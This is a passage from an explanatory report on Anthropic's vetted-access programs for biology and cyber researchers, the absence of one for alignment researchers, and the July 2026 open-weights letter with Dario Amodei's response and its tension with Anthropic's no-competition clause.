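Anthropic lets some outsiders work with fewer restrictions, but not for AI research. It vets people and organisations through its Life Sciences Verification Program and Cyber Verification Program, and can then relax the safeguards in their field. It expanded both programs shortly before it launched Fable 5.2, and organisations could apply through them for access to Mythos 5.2. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no equivalent for alignment researchers, academics or open-model developers. The wider-access plans on the October help page also cover only cyberdefence and biology.

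Vetting can address the worry about biology because most biologists have no wish to build a weapon, though a mistake in vetting a biologist could have far worse consequences than a mistake in vetting a machine-learning student. It does less to address the worry about competing models, because a respectable company can be exactly the kind of competitor Anthropic doesn't want to help. Vetting would work about as well for an alignment group that releases no general-purpose model as it does for biologists, and Anthropic hasn't publicly explained why it offers nothing similar.

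Such a group can report a wrongly blocked request through the "Send feedback" option, or ask for approval under the commercial terms. Anthropic doesn't say in its guide whether that approval would also switch off the classifier.

### The open-weights letter

In July the argument about open models moved from Anthropic's contract to government policy. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of distilling American models.

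Technology companies responded with a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated 24 July. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, counted 25 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. By Monday 27 July, Anthropic was the only major American AI laboratory that had not signed. The letter had 235 signatories when Willison (2026) described it on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*.

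The signatories argued that being closed doesn't make a model safe, since closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Researchers had similarly complained in June that they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had weakened an answer from Fable 5.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on the company's website on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He supported tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that an attacker might be able to turn a virus into a weapon quickly,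 while a defence could take years.

Amodei didn't discuss the no-competition clause. His position is consistent with it, because a company can oppose a ban on open models without helping anyone build them. But his position and the clause rest on different principles. He wrote approvingly of proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from the safety tests, while the clause has no such exemption. A small laboratory could build a chatbot that Amodei would consider a public good and still breach Anthropic's terms by using Claude to write the training code.

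There seems to be no record that Anthropic later signed the letter or changed its position on open weights by early December. Signing would not necessarily have helped Will Brown and other open-model developers, because OpenAI and Google both signed and still had terms restricting the use of their services to build competing models.
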